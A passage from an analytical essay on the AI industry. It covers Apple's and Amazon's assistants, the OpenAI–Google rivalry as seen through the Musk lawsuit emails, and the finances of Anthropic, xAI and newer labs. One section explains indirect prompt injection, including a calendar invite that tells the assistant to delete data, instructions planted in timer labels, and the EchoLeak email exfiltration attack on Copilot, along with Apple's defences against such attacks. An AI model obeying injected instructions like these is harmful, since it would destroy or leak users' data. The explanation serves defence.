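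Apple, one of the companies people once expected to build dangerous AI, took longer to change. In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google described a multi-year collaboration and said that Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

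Apple lists five models behind the new software, two that run on the device and three that run on servers. The smaller device model has 3 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time so that it fits on a phone. The most capable server model handles complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that Apple refined its own server models with data from Google's frontier models. If that data consists of Gemini's outputs, this is a form of distillation, this time with the stronger developer's consent.

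Apple released Siri AI, the new version of Siri, to English-speaking users on 14 September 2026, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and added more languages on 26 October. It needs a recent device, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later. When Apple (2026) announced it in June, the company said it would not be available in China for the time being or, at first, on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Two people who say "Hey Siri" can therefore reach different software. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, explains that users of the new Siri app can also switch to ChatGPT, in which case the answer comes from OpenAI.

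Google, by contrast, dropped its assistant's name but remained the developer. In March 2025 it announced that its own Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones. It started offering Gemini on home speakers that October, and later extended the changeover on phones into 2026. Responsibility is easier to trace here because Google both trains the model and sells the product.

### What the assistants may do by themselves

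The new engines matter more because they can carry out tasks as well as talk. At launch, Amazon said that Alexa+ could complete tasks on a company's website much as a person would. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, said in Marketplace's *Amazon wants Alexa to finish your to-do list, not just research it* (2026) that it now completes tasks such as dinner reservations and shopping. Amazon's shopping version can automatically reorder household goods every month, according to Clubic's *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France*. It can also fill a basket from past orders, but the customer then has to approve the purchase. Amazon is apparently also working on a project codenamed Moonraker that would make Alexa better at tasks with many steps, according to Tate's *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant* (2026).

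According to Apple, Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, use what is on the screen, draft emails, and edit and share pictures. Apple's engineers explain in *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for programmers, that the system scores each action for risk before running it. The score depends on the type of action, such as deleting photos, and the situation, such as whether the model has been reading text from strangers. If the risk is high, the user has to confirm the action. Some actions also require an unlocked phone, and an app's programmers can make Apple's standard rule stricter but not looser.

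These checks mainly defend against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, a stranger could send a calendar invitation containing a command to delete data, and the model might obey it while helping to plan a party. Apple's engineers call this an unsolved research problem.

Even a timer could now be used in an attack. The engineers point out that timers can have text labels and that the model now chooses what they contain. An injected instruction could make the model write an attacker's text into a label. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the model reads that text again and might follow it. In the 2010s, the assistant just stored a label such as "pasta" and read it back.

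In 2025, the security firm Aim Security discovered a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that businesses use. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the attack, called EchoLeak. One email could plant instructions that the assistant carried out later, when the recipient asked about something else, and an image that loaded automatically sent out the stolen data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the difficulty is the chain of permissions linking a model to many apps. Asking the user to confirm helps only if the user notices, and the software in Portland had also asked for confirmation.

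This makes a forecast about a brand hard to score. Someone who predicted in 2019 that Alexa would stay too simple to be dangerous was right about the engine it used then, but Alexa+ no longer uses that engine. If someone else predicted that Amazon would turn Alexa into a powerful AI, they have to decide how much credit belongs to Anthropic. It would be better to forecast what a particular model with particular permissions will do, and to revise the forecast when either changes.

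The brand still determines much of a model's reach. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports more than 600 million Alexa devices. Not all of them run Alexa+, but Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that Alexa+ is now free for every Prime member. An entrant's model such as Claude can therefore reach many homes where nobody uses its own app. Amazon could send those homes' hardest requests to a different developer tomorrow without changing the Alexa name.

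## OpenAI against Google, 2015 to 2025

Apple and Amazon turned to other developers for help with the models behind their assistants, but Google had less need to. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, and it had a working chatbot by 2020. But the product that made chatbots famous, ChatGPT, came from OpenAI, which its founders set up in 2015 largely because they feared what Google would do with AI.

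OpenAI's founders left an unusually good record of what they expected. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its change from a non-profit to a profit-seeking company, and the case made many of their private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence. Each side picked emails that helped its case, and the record is also one-sided about Google. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), the former DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas called most of what the emails say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". The emails are still worth scoring as forecasts, because they have dates and people wrote them to persuade one another, not to impress the public. The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises, because a jury found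 in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

### Why Google looked unbeatable

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old, and AlexNet owed much of its success to scale. It trained for less than a week on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. Many universities could afford that equipment, but few people knew how to use it.

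The three researchers formed a company with no products and auctioned it in December 2012. Google hired them by winning the auction with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Musk, Sam Altman and other insiders then saw DeepMind as the favourite to build AGI first.

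On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He was implicitly forecasting that Google would probably win if nobody challenged it, and assuming that the danger depends mainly on who comes first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a rival can itself raise the danger, because teams in a close race take fewer precautions. OpenAI's founders knew about this problem, and promised in their 2018 charter that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

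OpenAI's first success was in hiring. Sutskever left Google to lead its research, so Google lost part of what it had bought with AlexNet to its new rival. Musk remained pessimistic, guessing in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Nobody can score that guess properly because Musk didn't define a deep mind, and because failure would still be the likely outcome at 10%.

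### Counting papers

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next with 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk had forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

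Karpathy had warned that the measure was imperfect because some companies care less about publishing. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He expected it to have the most accepted papers per submitter in the field. That measure favored a small laboratory like OpenAI, but the objection to raw counts was sound. OpenAI introduced its language models GPT, in June 2018, and GPT-2, eight months later, with papers on its own website, so neither would have counted in a chart of conference submissions.

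The chart still correctly identified the company producing the most new ideas, and counting papers is much quicker than surveying AGI projects one by one. But the count gave every idea the same weight and didn't indicate who would spend heavily on one or turn it into a product.

Paper counts also become less reliable as research becomes more valuable. After ChatGPT appeared, Google made it harder for its language-model researchers to publish, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing the model's size or training compute.

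### Karpathy's argument about ideas and money

Late that evening Karpathy sent Musk a longer and better argument. He wrote that progress in AI came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that anyone could re-implement a published improvement almost immediately. By publishing its research, OpenAI might therefore be helping Google for free, since Google could apply each idea at a scale that OpenAI couldn't afford.

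OpenAI had far less money than Google. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing, and the net income of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about $20 billion. OpenAI depended on donations. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million in total and all other donors together gave a little over $90 million. Karpathy thought the most promising solution was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for research with the profits from self-driving cars. Apple and Amazon seemed to him to have the wrong culture, and he could see no other route to "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk agreed, but neither was a neutral judge, since Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there.

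The argument depends on the claims that ideas spread quickly and that capital on Google's scale was out of reach. Both claims turned out to be partly wrong.

### How a published idea became a lead

Google published the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani and colleagues. The leading language networks before it read text one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so they couldn't process the 500th word until they had finished the 499th. A transformer compares all the words in a passage directly. For each word, it computes a query (what the word is looking for), a key (what it offers to other words) and a value (the information it passes on). With these stacked into the tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the central step is

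$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of each key. The model multiplies each query by every key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In the last section's sentence about the book that won't fit in the red box "because it is too small", the word "it" might give "box" a weight of 0.8 and "book" 0.1, and so draw most of its information from "box". During training, the model can do this for every word at the same time in a few large multiplications, which GPUs do well.

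The transformer arrived just as engineers were learning to make many chips work on one problem. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than powerful ideas. By June 2017 Sutskever was attributing 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. His view changed, according to emails that OpenAI published, because hundreds of GPUs could now run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could, in about the same time. Previously, a large cluster had let a company run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much equipment as before. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000.

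Sutskever was right about the inputs to progress but much too optimistic about the results. In July 2017 he expected that within three years engineers would completely solve robotics, and AI would consistently win programming competitions and prove a long-standing theorem. None of that had happened by July 2020.

OpenAI then worked out how much additional compute was worth. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, several of whom went on to found Anthropic, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word. When they divided the compute *C* sensibly between model size and training time, the loss followed a simple curve:

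$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. These gains continued steadily over a huge range of compute, so a laboratory could run a series of cheap experiments, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. It couldn't use the curve to predict which new abilities a lower loss would bring.

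GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a bet on that curve. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 took roughly 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A chip doing 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> useful operations a second would need about 250 years for this, or about nine days if 10,000 such chips shared the work perfectly. Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI that month. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the companies' first joint supercomputer, according to GeekWire's report on the 2026 court testimony of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

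Getting many chips to work together efficiently takes a great deal of engineering. Engineers have to split the model across machines, keep the machines supplied with data and recover when one fails, and research papers contain little of this knowledge. Microsoft learned how much it mattered when it tried to copy BERT-large, a transformer that Google had described in 2018. In a June 2019 email to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, Scott wrote that training the model took about six months, even though Google had published the design (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Google had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had been able to spend a year putting the model into its products and starting on larger ones. BERT-large had 340 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

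Karpathy was therefore wrong that anyone could use a new idea almost immediately, at least for ideas that needed a large cluster. The email doesn't refute the narrower worry that Google would copy OpenAI, because Google had the infrastructure that Microsoft lacked.

Google also gained from its own invention, but mainly in products where it was already strong. Scott noted that models like BERT had raised one measure of how well Google Search answered questions by 10 percentage points. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which helps a search engine interpret a query. GPT could write because it learned to predict what comes next. OpenAI had no search engine to improve and kept making GPT bigger.

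### Microsoft's money and Musk's "0%"

Karpathy's email didn't mention Microsoft, which eventually funded OpenAI's work and whose cloud OpenAI had used since 2016. The omission is more understandable given what Microsoft's own executives were writing that month. Nadella couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft, according to emails quoted by TechCentral.ie. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the case. Microsoft had already turned down OpenAI's request for the computing power to master the video game Dota 2, and Google had taken the contract.

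On 26 December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Seven months later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023. Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella and Scott went ahead partly because they liked OpenAI's work on language models and partly because Google's lead frightened them. A memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the first investment warned that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. Google's dominance thus helped persuade a rich company to fund a challenger,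 a possibility that neither Karpathy nor Musk seems to have considered.

Many people would score the 0% as a spectacular failure, but that ignores its condition. Let *R* mean that OpenAI becomes relevant and *D* that a dramatic change happens. The overall chance is

$$P(R) = P(D)\,P(R \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(R \mid \text{not } D)$$

Musk set only the last factor to zero, and since the dramatic change did happen, nobody can know whether that was right. His more serious fault was leaving out the chance that OpenAI would change and then succeed. If a dramatic change had a 30% chance, and OpenAI had a 30% chance of succeeding after it, the overall chance would have been 9%, which is high enough to keep watching OpenAI. Musk also had some evidence that a change was coming, because nine days earlier Altman had told him about a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

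Musk also did not say what would count as "dramatic", so a defender could treat almost any success by OpenAI as proof that the condition had not been met. An unconditional 0% would have been reckless. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecaster who gave it 1% and infinite for one who gave it 0%.

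The claim that OpenAI needed billions a year is easier to check. The figures below come from Brockman's testimony, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), from documents that Kahn saw, and from leaked accounts described by Quartz (2026). They don't all measure the same thing, but the differences between years are far larger than any discrepancy this causes.

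| Year | OpenAI's spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $30 million | Computing |
| 2022 | $544.5 million | Projected expenses, excluding employee stock options |
| 2024 | $12.48 billion | Total costs and expenses |
| 2026 | $50 billion | Expected spending on computing |

Musk was right that costs would rise to billions of dollars a year. By 2024, OpenAI was spending $3 billion a year on training compute alone, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. But he was wrong that OpenAI needed that much immediately. Microsoft committed at most $3 billion in the three years and four months between its first investment in OpenAI and the launch of ChatGPT, which is less than $1 billion a year. Musk's unqualified statement in February 2018 that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google was also mistaken.

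### Why Google kept its chatbots to itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without expecting much. It had started building the chatbot early that year to improve its language model, using people's reactions to show the model which answers were good. Kahn reports that the first testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried making specialist chatbots for professionals, which also went badly, and released the general one almost as a last resort. More than a million people tried it within five days. Altman said afterwards that expectations had been closer to a tenth of that excitement.

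Google reportedly declared a "code red", but its engineers had built a similar chatbot years before. Daniel De Freitas (not the DeepMind researcher mentioned earlier) developed a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in a 2020 paper. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, recounts how executives refused to give outside researchers access or allow a public demonstration. A ranking of developers by their public products in 2021 would therefore have missed one of the best chatbots of the time. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google late that year and founded Character.AI.

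In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described one reason for such delays, now called the replacement effect. Suppose Google earns $100 a year from search and a chatbot that replaced search would earn $120. A newcomer would gain $120 by launching it, but Google would gain only $20, because the new profit would replace the old. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that this effect weakens when a rival is about to enter. If a rival's chatbot would cut Google's profit to $50, Google would be $70 better off launching its own and keeping the rival out. If both arguments hold, an incumbent will delay until it expects a rival to enter, then move quickly.

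Google's timing fits that prediction well. It refused for years to release a chatbot, then announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Search brought in about 60% of Google's revenue, according to Kahn, while Microsoft's Bing had only about 3% of the search market and therefore little to lose. Former and current employees told the *Journal* that Google executives worried about the search-advertising business. Mollman (2023) reported that in March 2023 Google's leaders were still assuring staff that Bard was a companion and not a form of search. But the replacement effect doesn't explain why Google denied access to outside researchers, since a small research release would have cost it hardly any advertising revenue.

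Clayton Christensen gave a different account in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Well-run companies listen to their best customers, who don't want a new product that is worse by the usual standards, and the market for it looks too small. Entrants take that market, improve the product and eventually win over the incumbent's customers. Christensen found that engineers at established disk-drive makers had often built the new product first, failed to interest their managers and left to start companies, much as De Freitas and Shazeer did. Chatbots also made things up, which is a bad fault in a search engine, and their market looked small. OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, about 0.01% of Alphabet's.

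The later part of Christensen's account fits ChatGPT less well. Disruptive products usually start cheap and appeal to people the incumbents neglect. ChatGPT attracted Google's own users within days, and each conversation cost OpenAI several cents in computing.

Fear for the company's reputation has the most direct support. Google's staff had seen Microsoft withdraw its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler. A former product manager told the *Journal* that Google's leaders had rejected a limited release of Meena because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. According to the engineer Blake Lemoine, a plan to release a version of LaMDA in May 2022 collapsed after he began claiming that it was sentient. Entrepreneur reported that when employees asked about ChatGPT that December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, cited "reputational risk"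 and said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

A company may prefer to attribute a delay to its principles rather than its profits, so these statements deserve some skepticism. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering explanation in December 2025. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google had underinvested after the transformer paper and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". His account supports the reputational explanation, but it also means that Google had failed to see how much the technology was worth.

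The fear was reasonable. Bard made a factual error in its first public demonstration in February 2023, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, more than three times OpenAI's reported valuation of $29 billion. A news report on the U.S. Department of Justice's website describes Google employees' anger at how the company's leaders handled the launch. The same mistake would have cost OpenAI much less, so the two companies could disagree about releasing a chatbot even if they agreed on how often it would go wrong.

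Google's caution also depended on having no serious competitor. After ChatGPT's release, Google changed its standards for when an AI product was ready, which made some of its researchers uneasy. This looks like the carelessness that Armstrong and colleagues predicted for close races. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and their success led Google to release its chatbot sooner.

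### Google's recovery

Google had delayed for lack of will, though few doubted its ability. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, DeepMind had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it beat GPT-3 on many tests because it was trained on more than four times as much text. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December.

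In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on many public benchmarks. Early the next month, almost exactly three years after Google's "code red", Altman declared one at OpenAI. He postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

Accounts of the recovery often credit Google's founders. Brin had retired in 2019 to study physics in cafés, then returned after the pandemic closed them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been writing code for Gemini and that Larry Page, the other founder, was helping with strategy. Hassabis had a strong incentive to praise them, and nobody outside Google can measure what they contributed. The advantages Karpathy listed in 2018 are a more convincing explanation. Google trained Gemini 3 on its own AI chips, and its search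 business could pay for them.

OpenAI still lacks that independence. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, according to Quartz, which was more than its entire revenue of $13.07 billion, reported by TechSpot. It kept operating only because investors covered the difference. Karpathy was wrong that OpenAI couldn't raise capital on Google's scale, but he was right that relying on investors would be harder to sustain than earning the money. ChatGPT kept its larger audience despite Gemini's better test results.

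The result of the contest depends on when one judges it. Musk's prediction that OpenAI was certain to fail looked sensible in 2018 and foolish at the end of 2022. After Bard's bad launch in early 2023, people could easily have made the opposite mistake and dismissed Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that February that some of the company's most successful products hadn't been first to market. This was a better forecast than most of those in the founders' emails, though it must have sounded like an excuse at the time.

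## Anthropic, xAI and the newer laboratories

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years after it was founded. Anthropic and xAI, which former leaders of OpenAI founded in 2021 and 2023, each had a frontier model in less than half that time. They took different routes, and investors have since funded more than a hundred other laboratories, hoping that one of them will do the same.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left after disagreements about how to develop AI safely. Early the next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five colleagues from OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. Anthropic's founders had built the leading language model, so they already had the engineering knowledge that Microsoft lacked when it tried to copy BERT-large.

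Anthropic started with fairly little money, raising $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Tunguz (2026) points out that these votes measure what people like in a chat, not skill at reasoning or programming.

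By then Anthropic had about $8 billion, including money Amazon and Google had promised. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, both companies invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

### xAI

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. His eleven co-founders came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. As at Anthropic, the staff had learned to develop AI at existing companies.

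Unlike Anthropic, which rented its computers, xAI built a data centre, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. Converting the factory and installing 100,000 Nvidia chips took 122 days, and xAI doubled the number of chips in about three more months. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, and neighbours complained about the exhaust.

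Grok 3, which xAI trained on Colossus, topped Chatbot Arena in February 2025. Grok 4 followed on 9 July, a day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Grok 4 scored 73 on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 70. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, over 1,500 times as much as GPT-3, and cost just under half a billion dollars. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later and narrowly retook the lead.

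| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | Early 2021 | March 2023 |
| First model to top Chatbot Arena | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| Time taken | About 3 years | About 2 years |
| Money raised by then | About $8 billion | About $12 billion |
| Main source of computing power | Amazon's and Google's clouds | Its own data centre |

xAI came similarly close on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The best models have gained about 15 points a year on it since April 2024, so a model five points below the trend is about four months behind. Grok 4 put xAI about one month behind the trend in July 2025, and Anthropic's smallest gap up to early 2026 was about the same. Only three months before Grok 4, xAI had been almost a year behind on the index. A developer's score stays flat between releases and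 then jumps, so a forecaster who checks it on one day may get a very misleading answer.

xAI did not keep its position. At least half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the firm. SpaceX now rents computing power to one of the rivals xAI had set out to beat. Its prospectus records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, suggested that SpaceX should probably "give up and serve the compute".

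That may be premature, since Epoch AI ranked the newer Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in the world in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. SpaceX still doesn't have the best model, despite owning the most chips on one site. A forecaster who ranked developers by the data centres they own would put SpaceX too high and Anthropic, which owns very little, far too low.

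Experienced staff and more than a billion dollars aren't always enough for a new laboratory to succeed. Inflection AI, which a DeepMind co-founder helped start in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and announced in March 2024 that its latest model nearly matched GPT-4. Within two weeks, Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff. Anyone who studies only Anthropic and xAI will overestimate how often such laboratories succeed.

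### What it costs to enter and to stay

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and its figures can be used to estimate the cost of reaching the frontier. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Reaching the frontier and staying there for more than two years had therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Customers covered much of the remaining cost. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

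A company starting today would need much more money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, about $33 million a day, the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021 would last less than four days.

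Future costs are larger still, though accounts of the filing give different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the lowest figure. Mint reports $900.9 billion, which covers all long-term purchases and leases, not just computing. Peterson (2026), an investment analyst who pieced together the company's deals, expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade.

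Almost all of this is rented. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in six months and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. An entrant can therefore rent data centres instead of owning them, provided suppliers believe it will be able to pay.

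In 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic was trying to raise money, and it is too early to know whether the prediction will hold, but the evidence so far mostly fits it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the ECI in November 2026. No American company founded after xAI has come close to them.

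### Where the newer laboratories stand

Investors use the term "neolabs" for new AI companies that put research before products, and estimates of their number vary. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports that the investment firm Leonis Capital counted 119, which have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that *The Economist* counted 29 with $23 billion in funding, and that fewer than 35% of those had released a commercial product.

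The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with two others in June 2024. Singh puts its funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that SSI has a few dozen employees, no product and no published research. One founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that its newest chips would increase SSI's computing power by "an order of magnitude", but neither company disclosed how much SSI already had.

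Sutskever is trying to build a model that learns as efficiently as a person. In The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he points out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, on far less data than an AI needs. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little when it is released and learns each job by doing it. The weights of today's models are fixed once training ends, so a document a user uploads affects only that conversation. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that SSI's first model was days away and could apparently change its weights while reading. No launch seems to have followed, so this remains a rumour.

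If such a model appears, it will be hard to test for safety. A developer can examine a model with fixed weights before release and expect users to get the same one, but a model that keeps learning may acquire a dangerous capability months after passing every test.

Thinking Machines Lab has been much more open. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within five months. Its first product was Tinker, a tool for customising other developers' models. In July 2026 it released its own open-weight model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. Its main technical bet is on what Murati calls interaction models, which take in sound, text and video continuously and respond without waiting for a prompt, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). Murati wants people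 to steer such systems as they work.

Thinking Machines has committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips from early 2027. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup* cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Spread over five years, that would be $10 billion to $12 billion a year, before electricity. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reports that in November 2026 the company was trying to raise $5 billion, which would cover about half a year of that spending. Nvidia had discussed supplying about half of the new money, as Dina (2026) reported that September in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Nvidia would in effect be giving a customer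 money to buy its chips, in return for shares.

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London company, is trying to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human writing. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from it. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round, and has been hiring from DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

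Smaller laboratories have narrower aims. Daily AI Bites, a news site, lists Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million for automated scientific laboratories, and Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million to design chips with AI. Jeff Dean, who defended Google's caution about chatbots in 2022, has left Google to found Discovery Loop, which planned to raise $1 billion, according to Sina Tech (新浪科技).

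A forecaster can be fairly confident that at least one of these companies will succeed and still have little idea which. Suppose each of the 119 companies on Leonis Capital's list has an independent 1% chance of reaching the frontier. The chance that at least one gets there is then 1 − 0.99<sup>119</sup>, or about 70%, but a forecast that names a particular company still has only a 1% chance of being right.

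### The case for an outsider

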